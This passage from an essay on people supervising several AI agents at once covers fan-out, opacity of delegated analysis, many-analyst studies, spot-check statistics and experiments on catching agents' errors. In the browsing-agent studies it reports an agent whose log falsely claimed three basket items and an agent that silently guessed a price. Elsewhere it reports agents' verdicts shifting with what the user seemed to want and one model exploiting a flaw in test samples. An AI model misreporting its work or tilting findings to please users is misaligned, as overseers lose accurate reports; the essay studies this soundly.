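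This calculation assumes a perfect timetable. In practice, two agents may finish together, so one has to wait. The person also needs time to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes two minutes per visit, interaction time rises from five minutes to seven, and fan-out falls from five to less than four. Olsen and Goodrich add that each extra robot gives the operator more to remember, so interaction time grows with the number of robots. Robots can also get in one another's way, as agents do when they edit the same file.

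The formula also omits the awareness a person loses while looking elsewhere. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be doing well when measured by its speed, because it is quickly getting closer to its target, but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that applies the wrong definition to 100,000 reports seems to be doing well because its progress bar keeps moving.

How long an agent can keep running is a poor guide to how long a person should leave it alone. Olsen and Wood's formula in *Fan-out* uses a robot's activity time, meaning how long it acts effectively before it needs a new command. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the operator's judgement affects how close the team gets to it. The study found that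 the two most common earlier models overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. An operator will interrupt a reliable agent too often if they distrust it, and will return too late to an unreliable one they trust.

### Developers with several agents at once

Some software developers already divide their work among several AI agents. For the ParallelPilot project, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organisation who regularly run several coding agents. Eight of them usually ran three at a time. On average, the developers estimated that they used several agents at once for 45% of their coding and only one for 49%.

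The developers usually started a second agent to avoid waiting for the first, but all 14 found that keeping track of the agents was work in itself. One could not remember what they had told the agent in another window. Developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response, and they sometimes returned to find an agent still waiting for an answer. One developer found that reconciling overlapping tasks afterwards took longer than doing them one after another would have. Another was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

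The developers had invented remedies similar to practices Hutchins described. Seven kept text files of decisions and results to remind themselves what each agent was doing, and they could also use these files to brief the next agent. Most arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance. Eleven divided the work so that no two agents would change the same thing.

ParallelPilot is a tool built around these habits. It proposes which tasks can run in parallel, records what each agent does, and shows every agent's state on a dashboard, where a card blinks when an agent needs an answer. Sixteen other developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents, tried to complete six small programming tasks in twenty minutes, once with the tool and once with ordinary methods of their choice.

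| Measure (average per developer) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The rate of completed tasks rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent when they stepped in. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also can't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because the tool planned the work as well. The developers therefore delegated some of the decisions about how to divide the work, as well as the tasks themselves.

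The developers in the experiment also didn't have to review the code or merge the changes, which is a large part of a developer's job. Finding errors in an agent's work is a separate problem, but the time it takes affects fan-out. If the developers had spent 40 minutes reviewing every 20 minutes of an agent's work, each could have managed only one and a half agents according to the formula.

Long and colleagues also cite evidence from other settings. In a six-week trial, people who used three research agents at once felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. In three week-long trials, DoubleAgents, which uses parallel agents to help organise events, reduced the time users spent reviewing. In another study, coding tools that were better at finding which tasks depend on each other finished about twice as fast and passed more tests. These results suggest that good coordination can make several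 agents manageable, though mostly in programming. Reid and colleagues regard software as an exception because programs can test the results and errors appear quickly.

An operator of several robots loses working time whenever one of them stands idle. The night-shift researcher doesn't have this problem, because finished reports can sit in a folder for a week without harm. The researcher can therefore start ten agents together and read their reports one at a time. But delay matters once the agents depend on each other. If one agent passes its definition of an incident to the other nine, the researcher has to check that definition before the others start, or check ten sets of results afterwards.

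## What people understand of a dataset that agents have read for them

When the ten agents have finished, the night-shift researcher believes that most night-time incidents follow a handover between shifts. This belief may be true even if the researcher lacks good reason to hold it, since a careless analysis can reach a true conclusion by luck. A researcher with excellent reasons for the belief may still not understand why so many incidents follow handovers.

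Suppose the hospital asks whether the two shifts should overlap by half an hour. If incidents follow handovers because the outgoing team forgets to mention things, an overlap will probably help. If they happen because both teams are talking at the desk and nobody is with the patients, it could make things worse. The researcher's conclusion fits both explanations, so the researcher can't use it to answer the hospital's question. Someone who understood the incidents could answer it, or would at least know which records to look at. Many philosophers describe understanding roughly this way, as a grasp of what depends on what, which lets a person work out how a change in one thing would affect another.

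A justified belief is much easier to pass on than understanding. A nurse who tells a doctor that a patient is allergic to penicillin has passed on nearly everything the doctor needs. An agent can pass on the sentence about handovers just as easily, but the researcher still won't know what the hospital should do about them.

### Processes that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science met a similar problem when scientists began to rely on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge of the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most simulations are essentially opaque to people because they involve too many computations, done too fast, for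 anyone to follow. This raises the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

The night-shift study contains both kinds of opacity. The researcher doesn't know how an agent classified any particular report, but could read the report and form a view in a minute. Ten colleagues could read all one million reports in about ten months, so the classifications are opaque mainly because nobody has the time to check them. The language model's calculations are opaque in the other sense, because no one could follow the billions of multiplications behind a single classification.

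It is less clear that the researcher needs to know about those multiplications. We trust a colleague's reading of a report without knowing what their neurons did. Humphreys notes a long dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between its input and output, and he allows that what counts as relevant varies. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

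Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the person's limits. The night-shift study could contain a simple case of this. If an agent sets a report aside without recording why, even a researcher with unlimited time and skill can't look up the reason.

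Seeing every record wouldn't be enough either. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could track every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only a mountain of computer tape, in which you would struggle to recognise turbulence or temperature. Similarly, a person could read a million incident reports and never notice that handovers matter, because the pattern appears only after someone has sorted the incidents by when in the shift they happened. Summaries can take understanding away, but a good one can also reveal a pattern that the raw records would never show.

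### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians had already argued about results that rely on work nobody has read. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer had checked.

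The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof was of a new kind because nobody could survey the computer's part of it. Surveying a proof means going through it from beginning to end and being convinced by it, as a mathematician could with a traditional proof. Here, mathematicians had to rely on evidence that the program was correct and that the machine had run it properly, much as physicists rely on an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

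Paul Teller replied that surveying is how we check a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. Mathematicians also rely on published results they have never worked through, so it isn't obvious that trusting a computer is different in principle. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that general proof-checking software could verify. This gave mathematicians much better reason to believe the theorem but didn't make the proof easier to survey.

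Humphreys regrets that the early discussion focused on whether this was a different sense of "proof". I find the mathematician William Thurston's diagnosis more useful here. He thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that mathematicians also wanted to understand why it was true. We can learn from a thousand successful checks that four colours are enough without learning much about why.

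The night-shift researcher has less to rely on than the mathematicians, who had a fixed rule and a right answer for each arrangement of regions. No such rule determines whether an incident "followed" a handover, so even an agent that works perfectly has to decide what "followed" means.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that we can gain understanding from a model without knowing how it works inside. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. A program that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help doctors understand the disease, because medical research has already connected the appearance of a mole to what is happening in the skin. Nobody had comparable evidence that faces reveal sexual orientation when researchers built a program to detect it from photographs, and the program might have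 picked up on grooming or the way people took their pictures.

In the night-shift study, the usefulness of the agents' count depends on whether a report that mentions a handover is a sign that the handover contributed to the incident. The count could help the researcher understand the incidents if observers on the wards have found that staff usually mention handovers only when something went wrong in them. But if staff mention the handover in every report out of habit, the researcher would learn very little from the count, even with a full account of the language model's calculations.

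I think Sullivan is right about what a model can offer, but the person still has to make use of it. The evidence from the wards may be in a journal the researcher has never opened.

### From a million reports to one sentence

The agents made several choices before the researcher could read that most night-time incidents follow a handover. Suppose they treated each report as one incident, and classed an incident as following a handover if the report mentioned one in the previous two hours. They excluded daytime incidents and 60,000 reports that gave no time of day, which left 240,000. They counted 132,000 of these, or 55%, as following a handover, and wrote "most" in the summary.

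Suppose that when something serious happens near a change of shift, a nurse from each team often files a report. Of the 132,000 reports that followed a handover, 30,000 describe an incident the agents had already counted. Only 6,000 of the other 108,000 reports are repeats. Without the repeats, 102,000 of 204,000 incidents followed a handover. That is exactly half, so it is false that most incidents followed a handover, even though the agents read every report correctly.

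The category may be the most important choice. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions by testing hypotheses on texts labelled by language models. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences, such as identifying a text's political ideology, with 18 models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. More often than not, the mistake was missing a real effect rather than finding a false one.

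Those models are now more than a year old, so the figure of 31% may be too high for current ones, but the pattern of errors is still useful. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the analysis could explain. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, while combining human and machine labels without a statistical correction gave 30% to 40%. Classifying a hundred reports by hand would be a good use of an afternoon for the night-shift researcher.

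Small data-cleaning steps, such as dropping the reports without a time, can change results. For *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to write code to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They ran each combination of model, prompt and settings ten times, for 480 runs in all. Even under identical settings, the estimates differed and fell into clusters, largely because the programs prepared the data differently. For example, some programs kept records with no department name, and some sorted tied records differently, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. Most runs still showed no significant relationship between the number of appointments a department made and its rate of reappointment, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

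The summary involves a choice too, because it doesn't compare night with day. The researcher had asked why so much goes wrong at night. If 55% of daytime incidents also follow a handover, handovers don't explain the difference, even if the count is accurate.

A reader can't reliably recover the choices made in an analysis from a written report. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and the prose of 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all of the same data. The prose alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were in the code but nowhere in the text, so many of the other decisions that readers couldn't identify were presumably described too vaguely. The human sample is small, but it gives no evidence that reports by people reveal more.

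### When many analysts get the same data

Researchers have measured how much these choices matter by giving the same data to many analysts. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine did not. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93).

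In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a similar study of brain scans, in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one dataset. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the data supported a hypothesis.

It can be hard to say why teams' results differ. Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams study immigration and attitudes to social policy. The differences they could identify between the teams accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in results, a figure that Balaji and colleagues cite, and about 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

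AI agents have now repeated this kind of study at far lower cost. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund, about seven billion rows. The agents tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. The work took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while a comparable study with 164 human teams took an estimated 27 years of labour.

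Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between the agents' answers. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose a great deal over those years, so fewer shares could be worth more in total. A reader who saw only the median across all 150 agents, a rise of 5.8%, would not have learned that the number of shares traded fell.

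I think this example shows how variation between agents can help someone understand a dataset. A researcher who received a single report, or the median of 150, would learn only that volume rose or that it fell. One who found out why the agents disagreed would learn how volume, price and the number of shares are related. But this case was unusually clear. For market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation, and even a computational detail (whether agents used a measure's absolute value or kept its sign) changed the median from a fall of 0.6% a year to a rise of 1.6%.

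Getting the agents to agree did not help much. Gao and Xiao had other agents review each analysis, and 42% of the agents then changed the measure they used, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. After the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread among those using the same type of measure shrank, mostly because they copied. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

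An agent's conclusions also depend on what the user seems to want. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one about red cards. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and others were told to find the strongest possible support for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most demanding instructions. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, including over half of those under the most demanding instructions. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling the agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

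### When the right answer is known

We can't tell from these studies how many agents were wrong, because nobody knows the true answer. Liu (2026) solved this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* by simulating the data. Four agents each received 700 months of investment returns and eight series that might predict them, and had to decide whether they could forecast returns better than the historical average. In 110 of the simulated samples, all eight series were unrelated to returns. The agents still claimed they could beat the average in 16% to 44% of these samples, while a conventional statistical test found a connection in 8%.

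When each of the three commercial agents analysed the same data three times, it reached the same verdict every time in 70% to 85% of samples. The open model Qwen3-32B did so in 45% of samples when there was nothing to find and in 15% when there was a real predictor. A researcher who receives only one report cannot tell whether another run would have reached the same verdict.

Liu also added one sentence about earlier research to the instructions. The table shows how often each agent then claimed that its forecast would beat the average. All three agents saw the same 160 samples, some of which contained a weak predictor.

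| Agent | Told that forecasting is very unlikely to work | Told nothing | Told that research supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These effects are much larger than the modest effect Bertran and colleagues found for a similar hint. This may be because Liu's agents had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough and the signals were weak, so expectations could influence the verdict more. Some of Terra's forecasts also exploited a flaw in these samples, but a large difference remained after Liu accounted for this.

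If so, a user can reduce the problem by setting the standard of evidence. When Liu told the agents to claim success only if they could reject chance at the usual 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried, false claims fell to between 0% and 3%. But the agents also missed more real predictors. In samples with the strongest signal in that experiment, Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and Sol's from 59% to 6%. When agents held to this standard report finding nothing, a user may therefore learn little about whether a real predictor exists.

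Gao and Xiao suggest going further and making the choices in an analysis visible. In their method, one agent lists reasonable ways to analyse the data, and another decides which are valid before seeing any results. The software then runs many of the valid analyses. Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten published studies at a median cost of $56 per study. Most of the valid analyses usually found an effect in the published direction, but far fewer also found it statistically significant. For one study, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another.

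The night-shift researcher could learn from such a table that "most" depends on how the agents treat repeated reports. The researcher would then understand the analysis better, but still wouldn't know what happens in the hospital, such as whether the outgoing team forgets things or whether nobody is with the patients.

### What a spot check can rule out

The researcher can check a random sample of the agents' classifications without repeating the whole analysis. If 1% of the classifications are wrong, the probability that 299 randomly chosen ones are all right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. So if the researcher checks 299 and finds no errors, they can exclude an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

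To exclude an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the researcher has to check ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) reports and find no errors. That number is close to 3/p when p is small, so excluding a rate of 0.1% or more takes about 3,000 checks. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 299 checks are about as informative for a million reports as for a hundred thousand. But the researcher has to draw the sample at random rather than let the agent pick the examples, and has to recognise errors, which people may not always do.

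A researcher who checks only the reports that the agents kept can't tell what the agents left out. Suppose the researcher asks for every report in which a patient received someone else's medicine, and the agents keep 2,000 of the million reports. The researcher could check all 2,000 and find that every one is relevant. But if 0.5% of the 998,000 discarded reports are also relevant, the agents missed 4,990 and found only 2,000 out of 6,990, or 29%.

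To notice this, the researcher has to look at the discarded reports. Relevant ones are rare there, so a small sample can easily miss them. A random sample of 299 would contain one or two relevant reports on average, but it has a 22% chance of containing none. Even if it contained none, almost 1% of the discarded reports could still be relevant. That is nearly 10,000 reports, which would mean the agents had found only about a sixth of the relevant ones.

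Suppose the researcher wants 95% confidence that the agents found at least 90% of the relevant reports, which means they missed no more than 222. To show this with a random sample, the researcher would have to read about 13,400 discarded reports and find no relevant ones among them. At a minute each, that would take more than five working weeks.

Starting with relevant reports that the researcher already knows about takes much less work. If the pharmacy has its own list of 100 such mix-ups, the researcher can check how many of them the agents kept. If they kept 29, they probably found between a fifth and two fifths of all relevant reports. But the pharmacy's cases may be easier to recognise than most, because someone has already noticed them.

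None of these checks would have revealed the repeated reports in the handover study. The agents classified each report correctly but counted two reports of the same incident as two incidents. Checking individual records gives the researcher better reason to trust the classifications, but it can't show whether the agents counted the right thing.

### Feeling that one understands

The researcher may also feel they understand the incidents when they don't. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could make scientists produce more while understanding less, and described several illusions that might lead to this.

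People with an illusion of explanatory depth think they can explain something better than they can. In the usual demonstration, people rate their understanding of a zip or a flush toilet fairly highly, then lower the rating when they have to explain step by step how it works. A researcher who has read ten clear pages about handovers might be equally confident until someone asks about overlapping the shifts. Adhikari argues that fluent AI prose makes this mistake easier to make. He also suggests that directing an AI assistant feels like intellectual work, which would strengthen the illusion for someone who has spent a day managing ten agents.

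An illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one has considered every possible explanation, when one has considered only those that the tools can test. The agents could look for causes that staff write down. If nurses never mention that a corridor is badly lit, ten agents can search a million reports and not find it. Gao and Xiao's results give some support to this worry. All 150 of their agents estimated a trend with the same type of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen for similar questions. (The instructions may have encouraged this.)

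Messeri and Crockett's illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint of its own, or represents every standpoint. Liu's table is good evidence against that belief, because one sentence from the user moved the agents' verdicts by 29 to 53 percentage points.

Scientists have long relied on assistants and statistical software, and a professor who reads a student's summary can have the same illusions. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a scientist who uses ten of them misses the somewhat different accounts that ten students would give.

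A better reply is that agents can also widen a search. Gao and Xiao's software listed between 138 and 266 options for each of the ten published studies, far more than most authors would try. A researcher who sees the list should be less likely to overestimate how much the agents explored, but still could, because the list includes only options that some agent thought of.

We also don't know how often scientists who use agents have these illusions. The studies of zips and toilets tested ordinary people on familiar objects, and the experiments on internet searches mostly tested general knowledge. A researcher who knows hospitals well might spot a shallow explanation at once. The researcher can quickly check their own understanding by writing down, without the report, how a handover leads to an incident and what would prevent it.

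### Looking at the data oneself

People who explore data directly often notice things they were not looking for. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets with almost identical averages, variances, correlations and regression lines. On a graph, one is a loose cloud of points around a line, one is a smooth curve, and the other two each have a single outlying point that distorts the regression line. Someone who received only the statistics would think the four datasets were the same.

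Even people who have the data can miss what their question doesn't direct them to. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students a made-up dataset of people's daily steps and body mass index that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Some students had specific hypotheses to test, and others were asked only what they could conclude. The students without hypotheses were much more likely to find the gorilla. There were only 33 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result is plausible. A delegated task resembles the version with hypotheses, because the agent starts from the user's question.

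The filtering in Yager's exocortex would add to this, because a scientist who sees only what the agents flagged as important has fewer chances to notice something odd. In the night-shift study, for example, a person reading the reports might notice that two describe the same fall in different handwriting or wording, and start to wonder whether other falls were also reported twice.

But direct exploration also produces false discoveries. Emanuel Zgraggen and colleagues asked people to explore simulated data with a visual analysis tool and report what they found. Over 60% of the reported insights were false, because people who look at many graphs will see patterns that are only noise. This figure isn't comparable with the 16% to 44% in Liu's study, where the agents answered a single question about data with no real pattern to find. People who explore data themselves become familiar with it,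 but they don't necessarily end up with more accurate beliefs, and they still need a separate test of what they think they saw.

An experiment could test whether this familiarity improves understanding. One group could explore the records while another received an agent's report. Both would then predict the effect of a change that the report didn't discuss, such as the overlapping shifts.

In the meantime, the night-shift researcher could spend a little over three hours reading 200 random reports before the agents start. That should be enough to see how staff write about handovers, whether repeats are common, and which categories make sense. It would also give the researcher an expectation to compare with the agents' result. It would not help with rare problems. If a faulty pump appears in 30 of the million reports, a sample of 200 has about a 0.6% chance of including even one of them. The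 researcher needs the agents to find problems like this, and needs to have told them to report rare ones.

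## How well people check the work of an agent

Reading 299 of the agents' classifications is useful only if the researcher can recognise a wrong one. Experiments with programmers and office workers suggest that people often miss an agent's errors even when looking for them.

An AI agent writes a program to add up what each member of a club owes. The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent makes one mistake, so the program ignores refunds too. The person who asked for it first has to notice that it needs checking, even though it runs and prints plausible totals. Next they have to choose evidence that could expose the mistake. A charge of £40 followed by a refund of £40 would expose it, because the member should then owe nothing. The program handles the supplied example and cancelled charges correctly, so testing those again would not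 help. The person also has to read the result correctly, since a total of £40 looks fine to someone who has forgotten about the refund. Finally, they have to act on the result by correcting the rule and running the test again.

### What earlier automation taught

Researchers first encountered these problems in cockpits and control rooms. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who no longer does the routine work gets out of practice and loses track of what is going on, which leaves them less prepared to take over.

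In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents. They add that the user now has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, and judge whether its results are right and its steps safe, all at the same time. Much of the paper concerns the slow loss of skill, but part of the problem exists from the first day, because someone who didn't do the work knows less about it than someone who did.

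The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The evidence for it comes from aviation, machine monitoring and, more recently, medical diagnosis with AI. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The night-shift researcher makes an error of commission if they accept a wrong cause that the agents reported, and an error of omission if they overlook the faulty pump because no agent mentioned it.

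Checking less is often sensible, though. Before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or after the system had done well a few times. One interviewee described this as a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards how little they had checked, for example when an AI system turned out to have cited an article that didn't exist.

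### Seventy-one silent defects

The experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the remaining one. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. Code that failed visibly did not pass these checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

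Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects analysed, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues could not include one participant's last task because there was no record of it. For the rest, they traced how far each attempt got.

| Where the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A test of a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
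| Evidence of the defect, which the participant didn't recognise | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from not checking. In 28, the participant checked but never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. The first two steps aren't clearly separate, because someone who types "check this" may not seriously think anything is wrong. Still, a reminder to check would probably have done little to help people who were already checking.

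Participants had little idea which defects they had missed. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. These thoroughness ratings were much less useful for comparing one person with another. Users would therefore do better to ask themselves whether they checked as carefully as they usually do than whether they are sure.

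Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases they resolved and 5.8 on those they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that people should just take longer. Results also varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people caught the refund mistake, in a task that took about six minutes on average. Only one of 12 caught the mistake in a timetable program, which merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped, although that task took nearly nine minutes.

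A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. I am more cautious, because participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the failure had only made people temporarily more alert, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not 9%. The correct result might have made them trust the agent more than they did at the start, but with six people, chance is at least as good an explanation.

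The improvement between rounds is based on more cases. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to check, but they recognised the defect in 19 cases instead of 11. Between rounds, they saw how their first three programs had done, and one participant then suspected a trap in the questions. This feedback may have helped, as may practice, but people who delegate real tasks seldom learn within an hour which errors they missed.

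Experienced programmers did better. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### A clearer display

A programmer can at least run code an agent has written, but someone who has asked an agent to find something out usually has only its answer and its trace, the record of steps and reasons it shows the user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors with different versions of a web-browsing agent's trace. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm.

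The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

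For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the steps, one was a short text with links to screenshots, and one was a "specification", with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

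The third study combined the best parts in a new display, built around the specification and linked to the full trace. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

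| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when participants found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because two people rejected a correct answer with the ordinary display and nobody did with the new one. So the new display seems to have made people faster at finding errors and more confident about the errors they missed, without helping them find more. But the intervals are very wide, and the first two are consistent with no effect.

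### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." For the aquarium, the steps might be to find the prices of a pass and a ticket, multiply the ticket price by four visits, and subtract. These steps look just as sensible when one of the prices is a guess, because they describe the approach and the error was in carrying it out.

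A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers often have one too. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 right ones and 240 wrong ones will look reasonable. About 27% of those 905 are wrong, so a user who reads the whole process and finds it reasonable has only reduced the chance of an error from 30% to 27%. Looking up the youth price would take less time and be a much better check, because a price the agent had guessed would rarely match the real one.

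People also compare the agent's process with what they would have done. A match is reassuring, but it may only mean they would have made the same mistake. A list of the agent's steps also leaves out the ones it skipped. In a search for tuna recipes, for example, the agent often failed to scroll down to the relevant section, and a summary of its actions might not make that obvious.

Sometimes an agent's record of its work is false. One participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes, read in the log that it had added three items to the basket, and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

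### How developers check at work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly for their jobs. Much of their oversight took place before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must not take, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the job into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work. Most of the checking came afterwards, and each correction meant another review, because the agent might have changed something else at the same time. (This also limits how many agents one person can supervise.)

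How much the developers checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly what the code did. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers took when checking an agent's work. The developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

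The experiments give reasons to worry about these shortcuts. Every silent defect in the programming study passed its tests, and sensible plans misled many users of the browsing agent. But a developer at work can write better tests than the study's compulsory checks, which were never meant to be thorough. One interviewee argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the product should do. Someone would then have to check the tests just as carefully, though there would be less to read.

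This evidence doesn't show how many errors people miss in real work. In the interviews, developers described their own habits, and nobody counted their errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers. In the programming experiment, four of the six tasks began with faulty code, a far higher rate than most people would tolerate. Since people watch less closely when a machine is reliable, they may have checked more carefully in the experiment than they do at work.

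The experiment may also make people look worse at checking than they are in practice. Participants had no stake in the club's accounts, and one said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. At work, a developer usually knows what a program is for, colleagues may also review it, and customers complain when a bill is wrong. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't include errors that people would notice a month later.

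### Listing assumptions and linking sources

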